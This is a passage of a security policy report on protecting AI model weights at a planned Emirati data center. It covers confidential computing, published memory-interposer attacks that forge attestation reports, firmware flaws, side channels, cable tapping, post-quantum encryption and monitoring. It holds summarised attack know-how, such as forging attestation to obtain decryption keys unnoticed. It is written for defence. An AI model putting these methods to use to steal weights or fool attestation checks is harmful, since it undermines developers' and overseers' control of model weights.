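On Hopper, the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory. A barrier in the chip blocks the host's software from accessing that memory, which is also hard to tap because it sits in the same package as the processor. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe Blackwell's GPU memory as encrypted, but they tested speed and assumed the security. The developer should ask Nvidia to confirm in writing that Blackwell encrypts its GPU memory.

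NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is the first to protect a whole rack as one unit, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. NVIDIA says the system is in full production. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE alone would hold about 1,200 racks, so the traffic between racks would still need its own encryption.

Many Gulf plans include GB300 chips, which belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation and typically come in 72-GPU racks with its Grace CPU. Nvidia extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell racks on October 21, 2026, when it launched Confidential Bare Metal (Sina, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). Confidential Bare Metal lets a frontier developer use dedicated servers in another company's data center and manage the software itself. Sina lists Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave among the cloud companies that support Nvidia's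 technology. Sina's list, which may be incomplete, does not include Oracle, the probable cloud operator in Abu Dhabi.

Nvidia says an earlier release of its protection needed a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which shield a virtual machine's memory from the operator. The Grace CPU has neither, so the developer should find out how the new option protects the CPU's memory.

*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an essay by elsiejang1, points out that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data center that runs them. A developer that runs a model on several kinds of chip therefore has to check each one. Google's TPUs, for example, did not support confidential computing when elsiejang1 compared the options.

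### What it costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without the protection on one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. Computation inside the GPUs hardly slowed down. The slowdown came from encrypting data sent between chips, so it depended on how much the chips communicated.

| Job | Slowdown or extra time |
|---|---|
| Inference, well configured | About 1 to 3% |
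| Inference, standard software without fixes | 30 to 40% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter model made of specialized sub-networks | 11% |
| Training the 41-billion-parameter model, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

NVIDIA also reports that protected inference runs at up to 98% of normal speed. In the training test, the protection slowed 8-bit training more than 16-bit training. The time per step rose from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds with 8-bit numbers, and from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds with 16-bit numbers. Developers use 8-bit numbers to make training faster, but in this test they were slightly slower even without the protection.

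These tests leave out the largest potential slowdown for a frontier run, which is in communication between servers. In a normal cluster, GPUs in different servers exchange data directly through their network cards. With confidential computing on, the tested system blocked this route and sent data through the CPU's memory instead. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU on the encrypted path to the CPU. Network cards commonly give each GPU 50 gigabytes per second, so communication between servers could be at least five times slower, though they did not measure a job on more than one server. An emerging standard called TDISP would restore the direct route by bringing the GPU and the network card into the same protected area, but it was not yet available on their system.

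Encrypted computation suits reinforcement learning rollouts much better than pretraining. Rollouts should slow down by only a few percent, like other inference, and they send little data between servers. For pretraining, even the 11 to 13% slowdown measured inside one server is several times the 3.5% financial advantage that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated for a pre-war Emirati site. This comparison assumes that the developer would not use the same protection at home.

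### What researchers did with physical access

In the autumn of 2025, university researchers published three attacks on confidential computing, each using a small device placed between a server's CPU and its memory. KU Leuven researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and then TEE.fail (summarized in Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). A fourth attack, from 2026, used only software.

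| Attack | Cost of equipment | Processors affected | What the researchers extracted | Did it defeat GPU attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4, an older type of memory | Sensitive data from protected servers | Not shown |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel third-generation Xeon (DDR4) | An Intel attestation key | Not shown |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 (all DDR5) | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine | Yes |
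| Attack on AMD Milan (2026) | No special device | AMD EPYC Milan | The secret behind the chip's attestation keys | Not shown |

The three hardware attacks exploit a weakness in how these CPUs encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted result until the encryption key changes. Someone watching the encrypted traffic can therefore recognize repeated values. In WireTap and TEE.fail, the researchers used these patterns to work out secret keys without breaking the encryption.

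TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on the DDR5 memory of current servers. Intel lists Xeon 6, the CPU family in Asad and Grunseid's test server, as affected. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with all current security updates. With that key they could sign reports for unprotected computers, and the reports passed verification. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsense in place of the software's fingerprints and still got Intel's highest trust rating.

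The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI work without any protection. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own and used the forged CPU report to make the whole machine look trustworthy, so they did not have to break into a GPU.

In the same way, Emirati engineers could use a stolen key to make an unprotected computer look like one of the developer's servers. If the key server in the United States accepted the forged report, it would send them the decryption key. They could then decrypt a copy of the weights, which a local operator could take from storage. The key server would record a normal start-up, so no alarm would be triggered.

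An earlier study put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. It now costs no more than the $1,000 that RAND's scale allows for an amateur, although the skill needed is well beyond most amateurs. The attacks are also quick. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key with WireTap took no more than 45 minutes. For TEE.fail, the forum post gives a time of about 15 minutes, and Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives three minutes. He adds that the TEE.fail attacker must also control the core of the server's operating system, which is easy for someone who has the machine and can start it with their own software.

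None of the three hardware attacks targeted Nvidia's Grace or Vera CPUs. These CPUs may be harder to attack, or researchers may not have tried yet.

### Why the chipmakers have not fixed it

Intel and AMD both treat these physical attacks as out of scope, meaning that they never promised to stop them. Intel repeated this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no mitigation. Intel has indicated that an update to the CPU's internal code cannot change how the CPU encrypts memory, so Chuang and colleagues expect the attacks to keep working for the foreseeable future.

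*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, explains the assumption behind this position. In a typical cloud, one company houses the machines and runs the software that manages them. AMD's design protects customers against that software but assumes the company will not attack the hardware. Many customers can accept this assumption because a large cloud company would risk its whole business by tampering with their servers. *TEE Anchor* adds that hardware attacks are harder in guarded data centers because outsiders cannot easily reach the machines.

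Guards can't protect the machines from the host state, which can order them to open the door. According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM lists data center technicians, police and suppliers as realistic attackers. A host state can give orders to all three, so the scheme still depends on limiting who has unsupervised access to the machines.

### What a key server can refuse

The developer can make forged reports harder to use. Chuang and colleagues mention two measures that some operators of blockchain services are adopting. The key server can require proof that a machine is in a secure data center, or accept reports only from particular CPUs on an approved list.

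Proof of location would help little here, because it would confirm only that the machine was on the Emirati campus. *TEE Anchor* proposes having an organization vouch for machines, but if G42 did the vouching, the developer would in effect be trusting the host.

A list of approved chips is much more useful. G42 expects to own many of the same AI systems as its tenants, so Emirati engineers could take their time extracting attestation keys from G42's own machines, with no risk of being caught. A key server that trusted every genuine Intel or Nvidia chip would accept those keys. If it trusted only the chips that the developer had recorded in the United States before shipment, the engineers would have to get access to one of the developer's machines. The developer should remove a machine from the list if an escort loses sight of it in transit or if it leaves for repair or disposal.

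The key server can also give each server only the part of the model it needs, which is a modest obstacle to an attacker. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so three eight-GPU servers could hold the 4 TB of weights in the earlier example. An attacker who had broken into three servers might then obtain all the weights.

### Firmware flaws

Attestation shows that a chip is running approved firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. Some flaws let an attacker obtain the keys used to sign attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described how to run unauthorized code on the security processor inside AMD's EPYC Milan chips and then extract the secret from which the chips derive their attestation keys. Someone who has that secret can sign a report stating that the chip has the latest security updates even if it does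 not. Milan dates from 2021 and is unlikely to control new AI servers, but the attack shows that a key can sometimes be stolen without opening the machine.

Other flaws have affected the same kind of protection. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed in February 2025 that AMD chips used a weak method to check the signatures on updates to their internal code, so an attacker could load malicious code despite SEV-SNP. The timeline also lists HyperTheft (2024), an attack that recovered model weights from patterns in encrypted data. Manufacturers can patch many firmware flaws, unlike the weakness in memory encryption, but the developer is exposed until the patch arrives. A developer should set the key server to reject any machine without the latest firmware, and should replace any machine whose permanent secret someone could already have extracted.

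The signatures also depend on the manufacturers keeping their keys secret. Anyone who stole the keys that Intel or Nvidia uses to certify its chips could certify chips that don't exist. Stealing those keys would be much harder for the UAE than physically opening a server in Abu Dhabi, and a list of approved chips would limit the damage.

### Leaks through power and emissions

A chip's power draw and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Since the late 1990s, researchers have measured such variations to extract encryption keys from small devices such as smart cards. In work first published in 2023, a group that included researchers at Radboud University recovered the weights of neural networks from Nvidia's small Jetson boards by measuring their emissions.

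Doing the same to a frontier model would be far harder. A server runs many GPUs at once in a noisy building, and the attacker would have to recover trillions of values. Encryption keys are the more realistic target because they are short and the chips use them repeatedly. Nvidia has closed some related leaks in software. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode turns off precise timers and detailed performance records, which could otherwise reveal something about the protected data. Turning these off does not stop an attacker from taking measurements with a probe next to the machine or a sensor on its power cable.

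Encryption also cannot hide how much power the whole site uses. The utility could use its meter to estimate how much computing went into a run:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of the peak achieved × time

Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE to match about 253,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Running for 90 days at 40% of peak, they would perform about 8 × 10^26 operations. From this total, the host would learn the likely size of the developer's new model months before its release, but nothing about its weights.

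Metal shielding around a room weakens radio signals, and filters on the power lines remove the fast changes that could reveal keys. Government agencies already use both in secure buildings. A developer could add them to the inner area that home-state crews would build, but shielding does not protect against someone who brings a sensor into the room.

### Hardware that could resist a laboratory

Better memory encryption would stop the published memory attacks. It needs an integrity check, which detects altered data, and a freshness check, which detects old data that someone has put back. The chip usually keeps a counter for each block of memory, adds one at every write, and mixes the count into the encryption, so identical data encrypts differently each time. To stop an attacker from resetting the counters, the chip checks them against a tree of fingerprints and stores the top of the tree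 internally.

Intel used stronger encryption of this kind in its early processors for personal computers, but dropped it from server chips to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. With the stronger encryption, every read or write takes extra work to check the counters, and the tree grows with the memory. *TEE Anchor* said in September 2026 that current products still lacked a fix and that a fix would require changing the encryption hardware inside the CPU. Servers already installed in Abu Dhabi would therefore need new CPUs.

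Tamper-responding enclosures erase the encryption keys inside them if someone breaks in. Banks keep their most important keys in small computers of this kind, called hardware security modules. The best ones have a fine mesh of conductors around the electronics. Cutting or drilling through the mesh breaks a circuit, and a battery-powered sensor wipes the keys even if the module is unplugged. G42 claims to meet FIPS 140-2, but only the top two of that standard's four levels require a response to tampering, so the claim does not show that its servers have such a feature.

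Putting a mesh around an AI rack would be much harder than putting one around a small security module. At Stargate UAE, 200 MW shared among 1,200 racks comes to about 170 kilowatts per rack, including cooling and other overhead, while a security module uses tens of watts. Coolant pipes and hundreds of cables would have to pass through the enclosure without leaving a gap for a probe. Each of the dozen or so repairs a day would trigger a wipe, and someone in the United States would have to decide whether to trust the machine again. If each rack also had one false alarm a year, the site would have more than three additional interruptions a day.

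A smaller enclosure around each AI chip would avoid some of these problems. In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a tamper-protected enclosure would hold an AI chip and a second processor that monitors its use. The design is still a research proposal. It is mainly meant to let governments verify how companies use AI chips, but the same enclosure could protect weights from a host.

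| Protection | What it would stop | Available for whole racks in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted links and protected GPUs | Administrators and most software attacks | Yes, in Vera Rubin NVL72 |
| CPU memory encryption with integrity and freshness checks | Known attacks on memory traffic | No known product |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | Opening or drilling into a machine without losing the keys | No known product; common for small security modules |
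| Secure enclosure for each AI chip | The same, with less to enclose | Research only |
| Shielding and power filters | Most measurements from outside the room | Yes, built into the room |

### How far a developer in Abu Dhabi can rely on it

Confidential computing would be worth using against an operator who is merely curious. A G42 or Oracle administrator could no longer copy the weights just by logging in, and if the UAE ordered the site to hand over its drives, it would get encrypted files that nobody in the country could read. To get the weights, the host would have to send skilled people to open a machine, which would raise its chance of being caught.

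Encryption would not stop a state laboratory that had time alone with the machines. University researchers defeated the protection on current Intel and AMD servers with less than $1,000 of equipment, and a state could also try methods they did not need, such as disturbing the chip's voltage or cutting open its package. A better-protected CPU might lengthen an attack from minutes to weeks, but nobody can say how long a given chip would resist a well-funded laboratory. The developer should assume that the host can eventually read anything a captured machine holds, and should revoke that machine's access to keys as soon as it is out of sight.

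Control of the room is therefore the main protection for the newest weights, and encryption is a useful addition. Rollouts could run encrypted, a few percent slower, in a small hall that home-state staff watch around the clock. A pretraining run that filled the campus would put far more machines within the host's reach, and no public test shows that confidential computing is fast enough at that scale.

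## Protecting the links between countries

Guards can watch a server hall, but they can't watch the thousands of kilometres of cable that connect it to the developer's other sites. Every way of dividing a training run between sites sends valuable data over that cable, whether the text of rollouts or a full copy of the weights. The developer should assume that the host state and some countries along the route can record all of it.

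### The route from Abu Dhabi to the United States

No company has published the route that Stargate UAE's traffic will take. Data would probably leave the campus on fibre owned by e& or du, the two Emirati carriers, and travel to a landing station, the building where a submarine cable comes ashore. Many of the country's cables land at Fujairah, on the east coast. The usual route west goes through the Red Sea, overland across Egypt and under the Mediterranean to France or Italy, then across Europe and the Atlantic. The route east passes India and Singapore and crosses the Pacific.

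| Stretch | Who usually owns or licenses it | Where someone could place a tap |
|---|---|---|
| Campus fibre | Local operator or developer | Ducts, manholes, the room where the carrier's fibre enters |
| National network | e& and du, under Emirati licences | Any junction or amplifier building |
| Landing station | A licensed carrier | The equipment that connects the submarine cable to the land network |
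| Submarine cable | A group of carriers, or a company such as Google or Meta | The seabed, which only a few navies can manage |
| Transit countries | Local carriers, such as the state-controlled Telecom Egypt | Landing stations and overland junctions |
| American end | Carriers and cable owners licensed by the US telecom regulator | The same places as in the UAE, but under American law |

A tap does not have to interrupt the signal. If someone bends a fibre slightly, a little light leaks out through its side, and a clip-on detector can read it. Diverting 1% of the light weakens the signal by

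10 × log₁₀(1 / 0.99) ≈ 0.04 decibels

An ordinary plug-in connector loses more light than that. A developer that owns the fibre can send test pulses down it and might notice a new loss at one point. On long routes, however, developers often rent a wavelength, which is one of dozens of colours of light in the same fibre. The carrier's amplifiers restore its brightness about every 80 km. The carrier can also copy the signal inside its own equipment without diverting any light from the fibre. A developer is therefore least likely to notice a tap that the carrier installs or allows.

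### How the NSA tapped Google and Yahoo

In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA had secretly broken into the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centers around the world. The report was based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and interviews with officials, according to The Tico Times' reprint, *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013). The NSA ran the project, called MUSCULAR, with Britain's GCHQ. The two agencies copied entire data flows from interception points that the Post did not identify, according to Statewatch's extract under the same title. Iowa Public Radio reported that in one 30-day period they sent back 181,280,466 records for analysis, including the text of messages, audio and video.

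Google and Yahoo guarded their buildings well, and Google encrypted its users' connections. But the companies left much of the traffic between their own data centers unencrypted because they regarded those lines as private. After reports that the NSA was breaking into these links, Google's chief legal officer said the company was "outraged", according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013). Google had already begun to encrypt its links and soon finished, and Yahoo had encrypted its own by the spring of 2014.

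An AI developer in Abu Dhabi would be more exposed than Google was. The NSA and GCHQ had to find a place to tap the cables, whereas the UAE licenses the carriers and can compel them to help.

### Encrypting the data twice

The standard defence uses two layers of encryption. In link encryption, a device at each end of the fibre scrambles everything sent through it, including the addresses that show which machines are communicating. In application encryption, the training software scrambles each file or message before it reaches any network equipment, and only the receiving program can unscramble it. The layers should use separate keys and come from different suppliers, so that a single flaw does not expose the data.

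Both layers usually encrypt the data with a cipher such as AES-256, which needs the same 256-bit key at both ends. The two ends have to agree on this key without sending it. A common method uses a publicly known point G on an elliptic curve, a type of mathematical curve on which points can be added together. The American device picks a secret number a and sends the point aG. The device in Abu Dhabi picks a secret number b and sends bG. Each then multiplies what it received by its own number:

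shared secret = a × (bG) = b × (aG)

Each device turns this result into the AES key. An eavesdropper sees G, aG and bG, but needs a or b to calculate the key. The devices delete a and b and repeat the exchange every few minutes, so someone who later steals a device can't use it to read earlier traffic.

The devices must also prove their identities to each other. Otherwise the host could place its own equipment between them and agree on a separate key with each. Websites prove their identities with certificates from companies that browsers trust. DarkMatter, the Emirati company behind Project Raven, applied to become one of these companies, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rejected it in 2019. A developer does not need such a company, because it can store each device's identity in the other before shipping them. The devices should also attach a cryptographic tag to each message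 to reveal any change, so that a carrier could not plant a backdoor by altering gradients on their way to the home country.

Carriers sell encrypted lines, but the carrier may hold the keys. The developer should generate the keys itself and use its own encryption devices.

### What an eavesdropper can still learn

If the encryption works, someone tapping the link can see only how much data crosses it and when. In the earlier example of a DiLoCo run, each site sends 4 TB every four minutes. An eavesdropper could infer that the model has about 2 trillion weights of two bytes each, or 1 trillion of four bytes. A transfer of 24 TB every few hours would look like a checkpoint, and at the usual 12 bytes per weight it would suggest 2 trillion weights. A pause might indicate a breakdown. When the regular transfers stop for good, the run has probably finished, so an eavesdropper could infer when the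 weights are most worth stealing.

The developer can hide this pattern by filling the gaps with dummy data, so the line always looks equally busy. This costs almost nothing on a rented wavelength, since the developer pays for the full capacity anyway. The developer should measure the real outgoing traffic before adding the dummy data, because otherwise the dummy data could conceal a theft. The host can still follow a training run by reading the site's electricity meter, so the dummy data mainly protects against other countries.

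### Why the equipment at each end becomes the target

An agency that cannot read encrypted traffic will look for a machine that handles the data before encryption or after decryption. Intruders did this to Vodafone's mobile network in Greece in 2004. Mobile networks encrypt calls between the phone and the mast, but the company's switches handled them unencrypted. The switches, made by Ericsson, also contained functions for lawful wiretaps, although Vodafone had not bought the system for managing them. The intruders planted a program that turned these functions on, sent copies of calls to prepaid phones, and hid the evidence. They targeted about 100 people, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers.

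Engineers found the program in early 2005, after a change to it stopped some text messages from arriving. Greek authorities later issued an arrest warrant for an American official, but no court has established who was responsible. The case shows that an interception function can be dangerous even when the carrier doesn't use it. An AI developer should assume that any network equipment managed by an Emirati carrier can copy whatever passes through it.

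The UAE has its own precedent from 2009, when Etisalat, the carrier now called e&, sent BlackBerry users in the country a software update. Users noticed that their batteries were draining quickly, and BlackBerry's maker said the update was surveillance software that could forward messages from the phone, where encryption on the network could not protect them. Etisalat said the update was meant to improve service.

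At a training site, the encryption devices should be in the inner area staffed by people from the home state, with all the carrier's equipment outside. Tamper-responding cases are practical for these small devices, but not for AI racks. The developer should control the encryption devices' software updates. An attacker could still target the training servers, which compute on unencrypted data, or the computers that staff in the United States use to manage the keys.

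### Recording now and decrypting later

A host can store encrypted traffic and try to decrypt it later. *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* (Woollacott, 2026) describes this as a leading concern for security agencies. They worry mainly about quantum computers, which, if large enough, could break the elliptic-curve method and RSA, two widely used systems.

Storage would not be a serious obstacle to recording the traffic. The example run would send about 1,440 TB a day in each direction. Recording one direction for 90 days would take 130,000 TB of hard drives, which would cost about $3.2 million at $25 per terabyte. A thief who wanted only the finished weights could keep overwriting the recording and save the last 4 TB.

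With reinforcement learning rollouts, the trainer sends the full weights once and then only the changes. The developer could send the first copy to Abu Dhabi by courier on an encrypted drive. Anyone recording the link would then get only the changes, which are of little use without the weights they apply to. This precaution would not help a developer that started from a public model, as Cursor did.

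### The cryptography findings of 2026

The replacement for elliptic curves and RSA is post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers too. The main American standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In a simplified version of the underlying problem, everyone can see a table of numbers A and a list b, where

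b = A × s + e

The list s is secret, and e is a list of small random errors. Ordinary algebra would reveal s if there were no errors, but the errors make finding s extremely hard, as far as anyone knows.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some problems of this type, which its unreleased models had found. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. The attack's running time grows more slowly than that of earlier attacks as the blocks of numbers in the problem get larger. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use blocks of 256 numbers, and their stronger versions use more blocks rather than larger ones. Even against the weakest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations,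 a number with over 300 digits.

The panel expects the attack to improve. It recommends using the strongest version each system can handle, combining methods based on different mathematics, and making each one easy to replace. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Anthropic as being "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

A second set of discoveries is more urgent for a training link. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the next day that the discovery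 was valid and separate from the lattice work (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

NIST (2026), which sets American cryptographic standards, assessed Anthropic's research and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had found the weaknesses separately and that the weaknesses do not affect those standards. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

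Nobody has officially named the affected methods. Valsorda (2026), who maintains cryptographic software, infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought, and that the attack does not need a quantum computer. Valsorda notes that the NSA tells operators to look for these curves but not for RSA. A more innocent explanation is possible, because the US government does not currently approve any of the listed methods for national-security systems, and the NSA does not call them broken (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one widely used 256-bit curve was broken. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company received a briefing, advises assuming that RSA is affected as well.

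A developer can protect a new link without knowing who is right. It can combine an elliptic-curve secret with an ML-KEM secret, so that an attacker has to break both methods. Since it ships the encryption devices anyway, it can also load them with a random key in the United States and mix in all three:

session key = hash(elliptic-curve secret, ML-KEM secret, delivered key)

A hash is a function that turns its inputs into a short, unpredictable number. An eavesdropper would need all three inputs, and no mathematical discovery about elliptic curves or lattices would reveal the delivered key. The data's security would still depend on AES. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an improved attack on a shortened version of AES that no production system uses.

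### How long the weights stay valuable

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for recorded data. It is at risk if

years it must stay secret + years until better encryption is in place > years until someone can break the old encryption

Frontier weights lose value quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, so two years is a reasonable guess for how long weights must stay secret. If better encryption took another year, an attack that became available within three years would expose weights that still mattered. A large quantum computer might well take longer than that to arrive, but an attack that runs on ordinary computers could be ready within three years, especially if another laboratory finds the same weaknesses. British officials do not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, but that is little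 reassurance when the adversary is a state.

The developer controls both ends of the link, so it can use post-quantum encryption from the first day and reduce the second term to zero. It shouldn't wait for official deadlines, because a host could record years of traffic before then. Britain, for example, wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. Some data, such as foreign officials' conversations with a model, needs protection for longer than the weights do.

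### Cutting, slowing and rerouting the link

Encryption does not stop the host from blocking the link, and may give it a reason to. In 2010 the UAE announced it would suspend BlackBerry's email, messaging and web services because it could not monitor them. It dropped the plan days before the deadline, saying the services now complied with its rules, but did not explain what had changed. A developer should get written permission for its encryption before signing a lease.

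Slowing a link is harder to prove than cutting it. Internet connections commonly use a protocol called TCP, which sends less when data goes missing. A standard approximation for older versions is

speed ≈ 1.2 × packet size ÷ (round-trip time × √share of packets lost)

The host could slow a link by discarding a small share of its packets, and the loss could look like a faulty cable. With ordinary 1,460-byte packets and a round trip of 200 milliseconds, one connection carries about 70 megabits per second if one packet in a million is lost. If the host discarded one packet in 10,000, the speed would fall to about 7 megabits per second. Newer protocols and many parallel connections reduce the effect. The host could also blame an accident like the one in September 2025, when damage to cables in the Red Sea slowed internet service in the UAE and Microsoft warned of delays on its cloud network.

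The host could also reroute the traffic, perhaps through a country that wants to record it. Each extra 1,000 km of fibre adds about 10 milliseconds to the round trip, so the developer could spot a long detour by measuring delay continuously, but it could not easily tell whether the detour was deliberate or caused by a repair.

A second cable with its own landing station protects against ships' anchors and trouble in transit countries. It gives little protection against the host, because the telecom operators e& and du both need Emirati licences and have the same federal investment fund as their largest shareholder. The developer can limit the damage from an outage by choosing work that can wait for the link to return, such as rollouts or synthetic data.

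## Detecting interference and withdrawing in a crisis

A developer that loses contact with its site in Abu Dhabi will not know at first whether an anchor has cut a cable or someone is opening its servers. It needs monitoring that does not rely on the host state, and a plan for removing its secrets from the site before it knows the cause.

### What monitoring can show

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
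|---|---|---|
| Tamper sensors on doors and racks | An opened case, drilling, light where there should be none | A probe outside the case; tampering during a logged repair |
| Cameras | Who came in, what they opened and carried | Small movements inside a machine |
| Repeated attestation | Changed software, a swapped chip | A report forged with a stolen key; a device that only listens |
| Hardware inventory | Missing drives, unregistered parts | An extra component inside a registered part |
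| Downtime records | A server that went silent without a known fault | An attack during a real outage |
| Teardown of returned equipment | Implants, tool marks, fresh solder | A device that someone removed before the return |

None of these methods would detect a carrier copying encrypted traffic, a sensor recording emissions through a wall, or a host decrypting stolen weights on its own computers. A clean record rules out clumsy attacks but does not prove the weights are safe.

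Random teardown is weak against a host that alters only a few machines. The chance of finding at least one of them is roughly

1 − (1 − share of machines inspected)^(number altered)

The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would contain about 21,600 servers, at 18 per rack. If the host altered ten of them and the developer took apart 200 at random, the developer would have a 9% chance of finding at least one altered server. A 95% chance would require taking apart about 5,600. Inspectors should therefore start with suspicious machines, such as those that went silent or came back from repair.

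### Who has to control the sensors

Sensor readings, like the site's logs, are useful as evidence only if the host cannot edit them, so the developer should install the sensors and hold their signing keys. Each camera can sign its pictures together with a random number sent from the United States seconds earlier, so nobody can pass off old video as live. The sensors also need their own batteries. Otherwise a power cut would disable them all, and the developer would have to assume that thousands of servers might have been opened.

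The host can still remove the cameras. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 International Atomic Energy Agency cameras, and the agency could not later reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime. The contract should therefore treat any gap in monitoring as a breach, even if there is a good explanation for it.

The developer should not be the only judge of the readings. At the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated, a 200 MW site earns about $550,000 an hour, which gives the developer a strong reason to explain away an odd reading. The outside inspector who receives the logs should also see the readings and be able to order a stop.

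### Telling a repair from an implant

A memory tap like the one in TEE.fail can extract a key within minutes, so an attack need not last longer than an ordinary repair. An inspector has to check whether the whole story of the repair fits together:

- The server's error records, already stored in the United States, should show the fault before the technician arrived.
- The technician should hand over the failed part, and it should fail again on a test bench.
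- The replacement should come from the registered spares, and its X-ray should match a reference image taken before shipment.
- The video should show the technician opening only the machine on the work order.
- After the restart, the memory should run at its usual speed and timing. A device between the processor and its memory lengthens the path for the signal and may force the memory to slow down.

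With about a dozen repairs a day, the staff could X-ray every part that goes in or out. They should also look for patterns in where repairs happen. If the site has ten halls, each would have about 36 repairs a month, give or take 6 by chance. A hall with 60 might have bad cooling, or someone might be creating faults to get access. The developer should investigate both possibilities and keep its newest weights out of that hall until it knows the cause.

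These checks work best on implants that stay in place. If someone attached a probe during a genuine repair and removed it afterwards, the video might be the only evidence.

### How emergency destruction failed on the EP-3

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3E surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The damaged plane landed 29 minutes later at a Chinese air base on Hainan Island, and its crew of 24 stayed inside for about 26 more minutes. In a secret report that Edward Snowden later leaked, the U.S. Navy and NSA concluded that the crew had enough time to throw all the sensitive material out of the plane. They blamed the crew's failure to do so mainly on a lack of training.

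Only one crew member had taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. The crew attacked the equipment with a dull 16-inch hatchet, breaking screens and controls but leaving the tuners and signal processors intact. Someone used the metal box of cryptographic keys as a hammer until it burst open. The officer who should have directed the work was swinging the hatchet and throwing things out of the hatch. Much of the crew did not hear that the pilot had decided to land instead of ditching in the sea, so they stowed a laptop containing top-secret software undamaged, expecting it to sink.

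China held the crew for 11 days and returned the plane only after it had been taken apart, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming*. The laptop came back with no visible damage, but its hard drives were shattered. The investigators believed the Chinese had copied the drives first.

The loss of cryptographic keys did much less harm. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) reports that 16 keys stayed on the plane, and that the crew had brought nearly a month's supply for a flight of about ten hours. But the Americans could replace keys from outside, and replaced all but one within 15 hours of the landing. Replacing the last, a worldwide GPS key with 250,000 users, took almost two weeks. An AI developer should therefore give each site its own keys, so that cancelling them does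 not disrupt anyone else.

The order of steps matters too. The crew cut the power to a recorder, which locked a tape inside. They also disabled their secure radios early and lost contact until after the landing. At a data center, staff should cut the link to the key server last.

The U.S. Navy and NSA recommended relying less on smashing equipment and more on encryption and rapid overwriting. They also wanted an exact backup of all electronic data kept on the ground, partly because nobody knew for certain what the plane had carried.

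### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Amazon's updates, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the fire department shut off the power at one Emirati site, including the generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn it back on. The firefighters had a good reason, but for hours Emirati officials controlled whether an American company's machines could run.

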